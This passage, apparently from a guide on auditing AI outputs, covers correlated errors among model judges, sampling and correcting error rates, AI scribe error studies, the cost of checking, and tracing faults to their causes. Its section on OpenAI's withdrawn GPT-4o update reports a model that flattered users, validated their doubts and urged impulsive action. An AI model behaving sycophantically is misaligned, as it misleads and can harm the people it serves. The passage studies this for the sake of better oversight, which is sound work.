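When GPT-5.5 reviewed code and could rewrite it, it improved its own programs but made Claude's worse overall, breaking 13 correct ones and repairing only three. Claude was the stronger programmer here, and a reviewer weaker than the programmer may do harm if it can rewrite the work. In BOBA-Bench, model reviewers were right about the code only 53% of the time.

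*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a reviewer's independence matters apart from its ability. The reviewers checked 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude caught 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. The mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using models from two companies. The study also has only one author, who couldn't verify the origin of the Claude review records.

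Studies of shared errors are more discouraging. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. But they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. For two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, that means both are wrong on about 5% of the questions instead of 0.64%. So when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

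A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much evidence a panel provides. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these three models ρ was 0.56, so the panel was worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 judges. Ten less capable judges with a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5. Adding weaker models to a panel of leading ones made its errors more varied, but the three leading models alone still had the most accurate majority vote.

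Models also share errors on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), two large models from different families made more similar errors than two models of different sizes from the same family. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised grading models shared nearly all their most confident errors with chatbots, even though the two work differently.

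These results differ from Litvak's, where pooling raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, because the two measure different things. Models that comment freely on a long paper pick out different details, so a second one can add findings, along with its own false alarms. When the models all judge the same question, the same cases tend to be hard for all of them. A second company's model is therefore more useful for finding additional faults than for confirming that there are none.

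### What to delegate

Delegating to a model is easiest to justify when it grades against criteria that state the expected answer. A person should still regrade a sample so that the results can be corrected for the model's remaining errors. Ordinary code should do any check that a rule can settle, such as tracing a number to its source or finding duplicated rows. Code costs less than a model and was more reliable at those jobs in Dong's studies.

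Models are also useful for finding possible mistakes in long documents, if someone confirms each one. Bianchi and colleagues had to discard only about one flag in six. When a source such as a transcript is available, the model should list the facts first, then check each one against it.

AI models are less suited to giving final approval, which depends on the auditor not missing errors. Models missed most of the defects in Dong's Python programs, most of the omissions in clinical notes and at least 29 of the errors in the psychology papers. They also can't judge whether an output is useful without knowing its purpose.

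Whether a model is practical for finding defects depends on how long it takes to check its false alarms. At the rates in Dong's Python study, a programmer would have to examine five or six flagged programs to find one defective one. At ten minutes each, that is almost an hour per defect. An hour is easily justified if the program controls a railway gate, but it is probably too long for a script that someone will run once.

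## How many outputs should be audited, and what does the error rate mean?

The error rate is the share of outputs that contain a fault. It partly determines whether finding one fault is worth an hour of checking. To estimate the rate, someone has to audit some of the outputs, and the estimate depends on which ones they pick, how many they read and what they count as a fault.

### Choosing which outputs to audit

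In a random sample, every output is equally likely to be chosen, so the share of faulty outputs in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the whole pool. Suppose the charity has used an AI model to write 10,000 letters to households about heating grants. A volunteer audits 200 letters chosen at random and finds 12 faulty. The best estimate is that 6% of all the letters, or about 600, are faulty.

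A risk-weighted sample deliberately includes more of the outputs that are likely to be wrong or could do more harm. Suppose 1,000 of the letters go to households where someone is seriously ill. The charity audits 200 of these and 200 of the other 9,000, and finds 30 faulty letters in the first group and 2 in the second. Dividing 32 by 400 gives 8%, but that isn't the overall error rate, because the first group makes up half of the sample and only a tenth of the letters. Each group has to count in proportion to its real size:

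(0.10 × 15%) + (0.90 × 1%) = 2.4%

The correction works because the charity knows each letter's chance of selection, which was one in five for the first group and one in 45 for the second. It fails if some letters had no chance of selection, as was the case for the 445 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI's filter never passed on for review.

If the aim is only to find faults, each output doesn't need a known chance of being selected. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* describes how disagreement between speech-recognition models can show people what to check first in transcripts of medical consultations. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for the prompts most worth retesting after a model has passed them a few times. Searches like these can find more faults per hour than random sampling, but the error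 rate among the outputs they select is a poor guide to the error rate among the rest.

In a self-selected sample, people decide for themselves which outputs to assess. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a pilot of an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. In 2024, 31 physicians in California volunteered to use the scribe for two months, and it drafted 7,545 notes. Each physician agreed to assess 20 of their own notes, ten on each of two days, but most assessed fewer. They assessed 356 in total, or 4.7% of the notes drafted.

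The physicians reported missing information in 18% of the assessed notes, invented information in 11.5%, and misattributed or wrongly included information in 9.3%. In 19 notes (5.3%), they rated an error as potentially causing serious harm if nobody corrected it. If the 356 assessed notes had been a random sample, we could estimate that about 400 of the 7,545 notes contained such an error. But the physicians were early adopters, who may be more forgiving of the software, and busy physicians may have skipped long notes or reported only memorable ones. These biases could make the reported rate too high or too low.

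The sample also gives too much weight to physicians who rarely used the scribe. One physician produced 809 notes and another only 10, but the typical physician assessed about 11. Weighting by each physician's total number of notes would correct this, but the data can't correct for how physicians chose which notes to assess. The pilot provides good evidence that serious errors occur and examples of them, such as a wrong instruction about metformin, a diabetes drug, but only weak evidence of how often they occur.

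Even a random sample gives a misleading error rate if it isn't drawn from the outputs people will use. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) studies models that predict which designs will work, so that people can skip some experiments. Two of these models had almost the same error rate in an ordinary audit, 24.7% and 25.2%. But when the predictions were used to choose designs, the designs chosen with one model never failed, and those chosen with the other always did. A team that generates five versions of every output and keeps one should therefore audit the versions it keeps.

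### How precise is the rate?

Another random draw of 200 letters would probably have contained a different number of faulty ones. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For 12 faulty letters in 200, a standard method called the Wilson interval gives 3.5% to 10.2%, so the charity could have anywhere from about 350 to 1,020 faulty letters in total.

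Finding no errors doesn't mean that there are none. If 1% of the letters were faulty, the chance that 300 random ones would all be sound is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

That is unlikely enough for the charity to be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. After n audits that find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

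| Random outputs audited | If none is faulty, the rate is below | If 6% are faulty, the rate is between |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 2.1% and 16.2% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.5% and 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4.7% and 7.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.2% and 6.9% |

Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many audits. The size of the pool hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so 300 audits are about as informative for a million letters as for 10,000.

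The right number of audits depends on the decision. For companies deciding whether to expand their use of an AI system, *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) recommends auditing about 196 items to distinguish between thresholds 5 percentage points apart when the rate is near 85%. The paper also describes a pilot at a bank in which one model met 80% of the requirements in a policy check, but the threshold for full use was "more than 80%". The pilot hadn't recorded how many items people graded, so nobody could tell whether the model had truly missed the threshold. Ali and colleagues conclude that the correct response was to grade more items.

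These calculations assume that the outputs are independent, but faults tend to come in groups. If one letter uses an outdated grant amount, other letters from the same batch probably do too. The formula for correlated judges gives a rough correction here as well. Suppose the 300 letters come from 30 batches of ten, and faults within a batch have a correlation of 0.2. Then they are worth about

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 107

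independent letters, and 300 clean audits put the rate below about 3% instead of 1%. Spreading the sample over more batches costs nothing and avoids most of this loss.

### Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes

So far the volunteer has made no mistakes. Real reviewers miss faults and sometimes flag sound work, so the share they flag isn't the error rate. If r is the reviewer's recall, f is the false-positive rate and θ is the true error rate, then

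share flagged = rθ + f(1 − θ)

The first part is the faulty outputs that the reviewer catches, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

θ = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the volunteer catches 60% of faulty letters and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. The observed 6% then implies

(0.06 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01) ≈ 8.5%

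In a pool of 1,000 letters, 85 would be faulty. The volunteer would catch 51 of them and wrongly flag about nine sound ones, for a total of 60 flagged letters. The correction also widens the interval from 3.5–10.2% to about 4–16%.

Even that range is too narrow, because the 60% recall is itself an estimate. If it came from catching 30 of 50 planted errors, the volunteer's true recall could be from 46% to 72%. The false-positive rate matters even more when faults are rare. If the volunteer wrongly flagged 5% of sound letters instead of 1%, the same observed 6% would imply an error rate of only 1.8%.

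AI judges need the same correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, discuss a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It would score a model that is right 50% of the time at 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time at 84%, shrinking the gap between them from 40 points to 24. Having the judge score more answers doesn't correct this distortion. People have to grade some of the same answers to measure the judge's two error rates, and once the judge has scored enough answers, the number that people have graded limits the precision of the corrected score.

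The correction assumes that both error rates stay the same across all the outputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model had a recall of 87.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The study used these rates for 65,704 pairs, but acknowledges that they might not be constant across such a large set.

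### Combining a model judge with human grades

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require anyone to estimate recall and false positives separately. An AI judge grades every output, and people grade a random subset. The average difference between the judge's grades and the human grades in that subset then corrects the judge's overall result:

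error rate = judge's rate on all outputs − (judge's rate on the subset − human rate on the subset)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of all the letters. In the random subset, it flags 10% and people find 15% faulty. The judge is 5 points too low there, so the estimate for all the letters is

12% − (10% − 15%) = 17%

This is higher than the people's own 15% because the judge flagged a smaller share of the letters in the subset than in the whole pool, which suggests that the random draw happened to pick slightly better letters than average.

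A poor judge doesn't bias the estimate, but it saves little human work. Suppose people graded 200 of 5,000 letters and found 30 faulty, including 15 of the 20 that the judge had flagged. The combined estimate has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, compared with 4.9 for the human grades alone, so the judge has saved the charity about 50 human gradings. If only 8 of the judge's 20 flags had been correct, the margin would have been 5.7 points, and the charity would have done better to ignore the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a refined version that avoids this by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative.

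Chen and colleagues also prove that the prediction-powered estimate is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction when the human-graded subset is random. Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because it can still work when the human-graded outputs differ from the rest. For example, a team might measure its judge on a test set in which half the outputs contain planted errors. The judge's average error on that set would be badly wrong for a pool with few faulty outputs, but its recall and false-positive rate could still apply if the judge catches real errors as often as planted ones. So a team should use the prediction-powered estimate if it can draw a random subset, and the older correction if it has to take its judge's error rates from elsewhere.

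People also have to keep grading outputs after the judge has proved reliable. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that when a system keeps choosing which outputs to send to people, the estimates become less reliable if the chance of human grading falls towards zero. An update to the judge or to the model that writes the letters can also change the size of the correction, and nobody would notice without new human grades.

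### One note in three, or nearly all of them?

Even a precise, corrected error rate depends on what counts as an error. The clearest evidence comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), a study of three commercial AI scribes. Like their study of omissions, it comes from Composo, an AI evaluation company that benefits if buyers decide that error rates need careful measurement. The authors say they used none of Composo's products in the measurements, and they published their prompts and findings.

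The scribes wrote 565 notes from the same 142 consultations, most of which were simulated or recorded with actors as patients. Claude Opus 5 searched each note 12 times, proposed 13,678 errors, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of these, under instructions to reject any they defensibly could, and a third model settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived were in 177 notes, or 31.3% (range 27.0–35.6%). Some were serious, such as an aspirin allergy recorded for a patient with chest pain whose answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording.

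Fox and colleagues then took about a fifth of the notes and changed only the review. These are the shares of the same 115 notes with at least one verified error:

| Review standard | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|
| Claude alone, told to refute where defensible | 27.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone, told to refute where defensible | 54.8% |
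| Claude alone, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 96.5% |

So the same notes have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on the standard, and that difference is far larger than the sampling error. The study doesn't establish which standard is right. A physician author upheld 20 of 21 verified findings and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12, but they also judged all 13 rejected findings they saw to be genuine errors. The strict rate of 28% therefore probably leaves out real errors. It also leaves out any errors that the first search missed, which is a particular concern for omissions because AI models are bad at detecting them.

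The best standard depends on the stated aim. A hospital that wants to know how much its physicians will have to edit needs something like the lenient one, because physicians will also correct small mistakes. If it wants to know how often a note could harm a patient, it needs a strict standard that also grades severity.

A published error rate means little unless readers know what counted as an error, because a company can halve the rate by changing that definition. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study in which the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers stopped counting clinically reasonable inferences as errors. In another vendor's study, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. A buyer who compared the first vendor's 9.1% with the second's 24.4% could easily choose the worse product.

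The same notes can also have very different error rates per sentence and per note. An older study that Fox and colleagues cite found invented material in 1.47% of sentences. If errors were independent, a note of 30 sentences would have a 36% chance of containing at least one. Real errors cluster, so the share of notes with an error would be lower.

The census also covers a collection that its authors put together, and a different mix would have given a different total. The rate was 43.4% for the recorded British consultations and 13.5% for ten scenarios that an author wrote without planning any traps. The physicians in Taylor's pilot reported some problem in 32% of their notes, almost the same as the census's 31.3%. This is probably a coincidence, since the studies used different notes, reviewers and standards. Neither study can show whether AI notes are worse than notes that physicians write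 themselves, because neither applied its standard to physician-written notes.

### When checking pays

Once a team has a rate it trusts, it can work out whether checking every output is worthwhile. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a simple case. An AI reviewer checks financial briefs, each of which contains nine figures. Looking up a figure costs 3 minutes, so a full check costs 27. An error that reaches the client costs 600 minutes to deal with. Without any checking, the expected cost per brief is the error rate times 600, so checking breaks even at

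27 / 600 = 4.5%

At an error rate of 10%, skipping the check would lose 60 minutes per brief on average, so a 27-minute check is worthwhile. At 2%, skipping it would lose only 12 minutes, which is less time than the check takes.

This assumes that checking catches every error and that repairs take no time. If it catches only a share r of the errors, and each one takes R minutes to repair, the break-even rate becomes

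27 / (r × (600 − R))

With a recall of 60%, the break-even error rate rises to 7.5% if repairs are free and 8.3% if each takes an hour. The charity's corrected error rate is 8.5%, so checking every letter would barely pay if its costs were the same as in the example. The interval for that rate is about 4–16%, so the true rate could be on either side of break-even. Checking would also leave 40% of the faulty letters uncorrected, or 3.4% of all letters.

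Low recall therefore makes checking less worthwhile, even though more errors get through. The better response is often to make checking quicker or more effective, for example by giving the volunteer the current grant rules beside each letter. Clinical notes show how much quick checking helps. The review *For the record* reports that clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit an AI-drafted note in simulations, and that in another study human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If checking takes 4.5 minutes, catches 88% of errors and prevents a 600-minute problem each time, it breaks even at an error rate of about 0.9%. This result is rough because the figures come from different studies, but it is far below even the lowest rate in the scribe census.

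A checker can spend a limited time on each draft. In Lijo's simple model, a human checker finds the most errors in the first few minutes. Suppose finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it loses 600. The best checking time is then about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are faulty and 4 minutes when 2% are. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. In this model, a better AI makes the work faster but the final drafts no more accurate, until the AI is good enough that checking isn't worthwhile. Lijo hasn't tested that prediction on people.

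Underestimating the error rate can create more work than it saves. In an experiment by Lijo, 30% of the drafts contained a planted error, but an AI reviewer was told that the rate was 3%. It skipped checking on 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it was given the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times in its instructions, understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work.

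A team that wants to stop checking therefore needs evidence that the rate is below break-even. For 4.5%, the rule of three requires about 67 clean audits. Lijo's drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its rate below about 2.1%, so by these costs the client could have done without the review. (Many of the briefs used the same company filings, so they count for somewhat less than 140 independent audits.)

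### Rare, severe errors

Suppose one output in 10,000 contains an error that leads to 600,000 minutes of lost work, or about five years for one person. That averages 60 minutes lost per output, so a 27-minute check that always caught the error would be worthwhile. But a random audit of 300 outputs has a 97% chance of finding no such errors. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a team would have to audit about 30,000 outputs and find none, which would take 13,500 hours at 27 minutes each. For errors like this, a team can't use an audit of ordinary size to decide whether to keep checking.

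An overall error rate can also hide severe errors. A new version of the charity's model might halve the number of wrong dates but occasionally tell a household to turn off a medical device to save electricity. The overall error rate would fall even though the letters had become more dangerous. A team should therefore count severe errors separately, and may decide that some are unacceptable, however many minutes of checking it takes to prevent them.

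If the team can say in advance what a severe error would look like, it can search for that error directly. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how often a model produces a particular kind of rare failure. The software starts many answers, uses the model's internal activity to estimate which are heading towards the failure, and devotes more of the remaining computation to those. On safety-related tasks, this was more efficient and reliable than ordinary random sampling. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

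The charity has simpler options. It can have software pick out every letter that mentions medicine or medical equipment for a person to read. It can also plant a few dangerous sentences in the volunteer's pile, because people often miss things they rarely see. Ali and colleagues suspect that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as an AI system improves, although nobody has tested this on their drafts. If they are right, recall measured when 6% of letters were faulty will be too optimistic once only one in 10,000 is.

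## How do audit findings change the statement of the problem?

The charity can estimate an error rate from 12 faulty letters in 200, but the rate doesn't show what to fix. The fault may be in the letters, the request, the tests or somebody's beliefs about the world. If the instructions contain an outdated grant amount, correcting the 12 letters won't prevent the same error in the next batch.

### Tracing a finding to its cause

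The first step is to confirm the finding, since auditors make mistakes too. After that, the formula D, S ⊢ R gives a rough order for the search. If the domain assumptions D are true and the output meets the specification S, then the requirement R should hold. When it doesn't, these questions narrow down the reason:

1. Does the output break the specification? Then the output is faulty. Repair it, and add a test, because the existing ones let the fault through.
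2. Does the output meet the specification but fail a test? Then the test is wrong. Correct it and rerun it on the outputs it rejected. Tests like this were a large part of why OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.
3. Is a domain assumption false? Replace it, record the evidence for the new one, and change every part of the specification that relied on the old one.
4. Are the assumptions true, but could an output meet the specification and still miss the aim? Then the specification is incomplete and needs another condition.
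5. Does the output do everything anyone wrote down, and the requester still can't use it? Then part of the aim was never stated. An auditor can suggest what it might be, but the requester has to confirm it.

All five questions are worth asking, even after one gets a "yes". For example, the electricity script used the wrong unit because of a false assumption. Its tests relied on the same assumption, so correcting only the script would have left tests that reject the right answer.

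Incomplete specifications are easy to overlook because they look reasonable. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) gives the example of a program that finds the largest number in a list. The condition "the result is in the list" is true of every correct answer, but it also accepts the smallest number. A full specification accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one, which here requires adding the condition that no number in the list is larger than the result.

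A practical way to look for such gaps is to check whether the specification rejects wrong outputs. Prasetya and colleagues asked 24 language models to turn plain descriptions of 40 programs into full specifications that a computer could check. No model got all 40 right, and automatically generated tests exposed some wrong specifications that had passed the hand-written tests. Careful auditing of the output can't replace checking the specification, because most of the defects missed by every reading in CrossAudit were in programs whose specification seemed to leave the expected behaviour open.

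### Repairing the electricity script

The first specification was "return the mean of the readings, labelled in kilowatt-hours". Suppose the charity audits that script and a few later versions, and finds one fault of each kind:

| Finding | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The script treats watt-hours as kilowatt-hours | False domain assumption | Take the unit from the manual for each make of meter |
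| The average doesn't show which homes use little | Incomplete specification | Ask for a figure for each home |
| The script counts blank readings as zero, so a home with a faulty meter looks cold | Faulty output | Leave blanks out of the calculation |
| A test expects "10.0 kWh" and rejects "10 kWh" | Wrong test | Compare the numbers instead of the text |
| The list has 400 homes, but volunteers can visit only 30 a week | Aim never stated | Ask what the charity will do with the list |

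The last answer changes the aim, so the charity writes down the new aim first. Each week, volunteers should visit the 30 homes where people are most likely to be going without heat. The charity then bases the new specification on that aim.

- Convert every reading to kilowatt-hours, using the unit in the manual for that make of meter. Stop with an error if the make is unknown.
- For each home, average the readings from the past 14 days, ignoring blanks. Put any home with fewer than ten readings on a separate list.
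- Leave out homes that the council records as empty. List the others that average less than 3 kilowatt-hours a day, lowest first, up to a maximum of 30.

Each fault then gets a check:

- One home's bill gives 11 kilowatt-hours for a day on which the meter file has 11,000. The script must convert that reading to 11.
- A street whose homes average 11, 12, 10, 16 and 1 must produce a list with only the last home. A street where all five average 10 must produce an empty list.
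- A home with ten readings of 12 and four blanks must average 12, not 8.6.
- The tests must accept both "10" and "10.0".
- If 400 homes qualify, the list must contain the 30 lowest.

The two streets in the second check have the same average, so no script that works only from a street's average can pass both parts. The second street also catches a simpler repair, in which the script returns the lowest user on every street.

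These checks don't cover the domain assumptions. Somebody still has to compare a few homes with their bills periodically, check how current the council's record of empty homes is, and ask volunteers what they found at each address. One fault also can't be fixed in the script, because electricity readings don't show whether a family that heats with gas can afford it. The charity can look for gas data, or limit the stated aim to homes with electric heating and note that it has left those families out.

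### Do clarifying questions help?

Somebody could have made most of those repairs earlier by asking the charity worker a few questions before writing any code. An experiment on asking questions first needs a complete and an incomplete version of the same request. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) creates such pairs by removing detail from the problems in SWE-bench Verified, because requests that were vague from the start have no complete version to compare them with.

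Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, used 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A coding agent gets an incomplete request and can question a client, played by another model that knows the full requirements. The agent then builds the software without further help. For two models, Li and colleagues also tried the same tasks with no questions and with the full requirements supplied at the start. These are the shares of tasks that passed every acceptance test:

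| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions therefore closed between half and two-thirds of the gap. Some of that gain probably came from learning details that the tests depended on but a human client might have been flexible about, such as how to start the program and what form its output should take. The strongest of the nine models that asked questions, GPT-6 Astra, still failed 33 of the 100 tasks.

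An agent can also get an answer and misunderstand it. After each agent had questioned the client, a separate run of it explained the requirements, without affecting the software. Between 3% and 6% of the explanations were wrong even though the client had fully disclosed the requirement. Where the explanation of a requirement was wrong, the software passed the matching tests 34–68% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 86–91% where it was right. It seems worthwhile to have a model explain the request back to the requester before it starts work.

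Clients can't answer every question at the start, though. In the real conversations behind these tasks, on average 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later.

The client in SWE-Clar always knew the answer, but *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the client doesn't. In its main example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through, with only the confirmation lost, so retrying would charge the customer twice. The owner hasn't noticed this, so asking wouldn't help, and the agent has to read the records.

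Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks like this, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. The first instruction covered at most two, and often none. Eight leading models completed 61–83% of the tasks on their first submission when given a full specification, but 3–28% when given the first instruction alone. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate the project, instead of carrying it out literally, raised the share of requirements met by 16 to 34 percentage points. A separate planning phase didn't raise completion for any of the three models tested with it.

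These tasks deliberately have misleading or incomplete instructions, so the drop is larger than in ordinary work. But Liu and colleagues analysed 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. About half of the useful requirements that users added later could have been worked out from the project.

### Reporting the rule behind a fault

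After a failed submission, the simulated user in these tasks described a consequence, such as an order charged twice. The models met 45% of the requirements reported this way in their next submission and another 15% in the one after. They met the remaining 40% in neither submission. When the full specification stated those requirements, the same models met 84% of them, so most of these failures weren't due to a lack of programming ability.

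Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts. In 11, the agent fixed the case the user reported but not the rule behind it. In 21, the agent ran a check that showed the problem but never fixed it. In 25, the agent made up its own rule although the project documented a different one.

An auditor who reports that order 4,117 was charged twice should also state the rule, if it is known: before retrying a payment, check whether the first attempt went through. The new test should cover other orders too, or the agent could pass it by correcting only order 4,117.

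### Erdős problem 728

Mathematicians had to settle what a question meant after an AI had already answered one version of it. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, tells the story. The problem concerns factorials, where a! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. It asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when

a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!

Taken literally, the problem has an easy answer. If b equals n, both expressions equal a! × n!, so the first divides the second. The gap is then a, which can be arbitrarily large. Erdős presumably wanted something harder, but the version on Thomas Bloom's website was vague about which cases to exclude.

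On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof in Lean. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle system had formalized it. The proof settled one reading of the problem, but nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that reading. After discussing it, people on the website's forum agreed on the intended reading and classed the proof as a partial result.

The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the agreed version and got a positive answer. On 6 January, Aristotle produced a second Lean proof. In Sothanaphan's write-up of the theorem, a and b must both stay below n multiplied by a fixed number less than 1, which rules out the easy case. The theorem shows that, for any two chosen multiples of log n, infinitely many examples have a gap that lies between them.

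Lean could confirm each proof, but people chose between the two statements by discussing what Erdős had wanted. They chose a reading that the existing proof didn't settle, which is good evidence that they weren't adjusting the question to fit the answer. A search then found no earlier solution, although the mathematician Carl Pomerance replied that his earlier method could be adapted to give a similar result, and wrote it up.

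### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, even though it had a written aim and a warning from its testers. It withdrew the update within days. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

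The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It released the update because trial users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

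OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the aim wasn't missing here, but none of the evaluations before release measured it. The update's training also relied on a doubtful domain assumption, that people rate an answer highly when it serves them well. It included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but OpenAI acknowledges that users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably added to the shift toward sycophancy.

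OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training and to the model's instructions. The longer account also announced changes to the release process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good.
- Evaluations before release now include sycophancy.
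- Expert testers' impressions carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- Announcements will list known limitations, even for small updates.

The first change matters most, because a new test for sycophancy won't catch the next kind of bad behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. But the change would also delay some good releases, and outsiders can't judge how many because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. A vague impression is only a suspicion, so the sensible response is to delay the release long enough for someone to turn it into a specific finding or rule it out.

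### Criteria drift

Reviewers often don't know exactly what they want until they see some outputs. Shankar and colleagues (2024) call this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners use a tool that turns a person's grades into automatic checks. The practitioners graded a model's attempts to pick out well-known people and organisations from tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but could only work out those criteria by grading.

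Participants changed their standards in two ways. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model gave such answers, they wanted to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. Adding criteria comes from learning about the task, but reinterpreting them may only reflect what the model can easily do.

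Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, found both kinds in a larger comparison. Ten experts in nutrition or mathematics teaching, ten lay people and five AI models wrote criteria for a task, then revised them after reading three answers. The experts added useful criteria when they saw faults; one ruled out specific diets after an answer recommended them for weight loss. But people and models also added criteria for things the answers already contained, such as bulleted lists. None of the experts had mentioned visual formatting before reading the answers, but afterwards they averaged between one and two criteria about it each. The models rarely added criteria for missing content, so a model that rewrites a specification after reading an output may just fit it to that output.

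More practice doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbots over two rounds grew more familiar with the criteria but didn't necessarily judge more accurately. In at least one case, they valued length and apparent effort more than factual accuracy.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested whether judgments of the same thing change over time. They had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds also included the same human-written idea, and the researchers weren't told it would return. Their ratings of that idea were only moderately consistent between rounds. The qualities they valued, such as clarity and originality, stayed about the same.

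Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the score for the repeated idea, which hadn't changed, rose by 0.44 points. After adjusting for that rise, they found no gain. Both increases could be due to chance, so the study is better evidence that individual ratings are noisy than that raters' standards shift steadily. Either way, a team without the repeated idea could have reported an improvement that wasn't there.

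### Changing the aim to fit the output

Revising a specification after an audit is often right, but it can also make a failure look like a success. When meeting the specification doesn't guarantee meeting the requirement, the easiest fix is to weaken the requirement. The charity, for example, could decide that it had wanted a street average all along.

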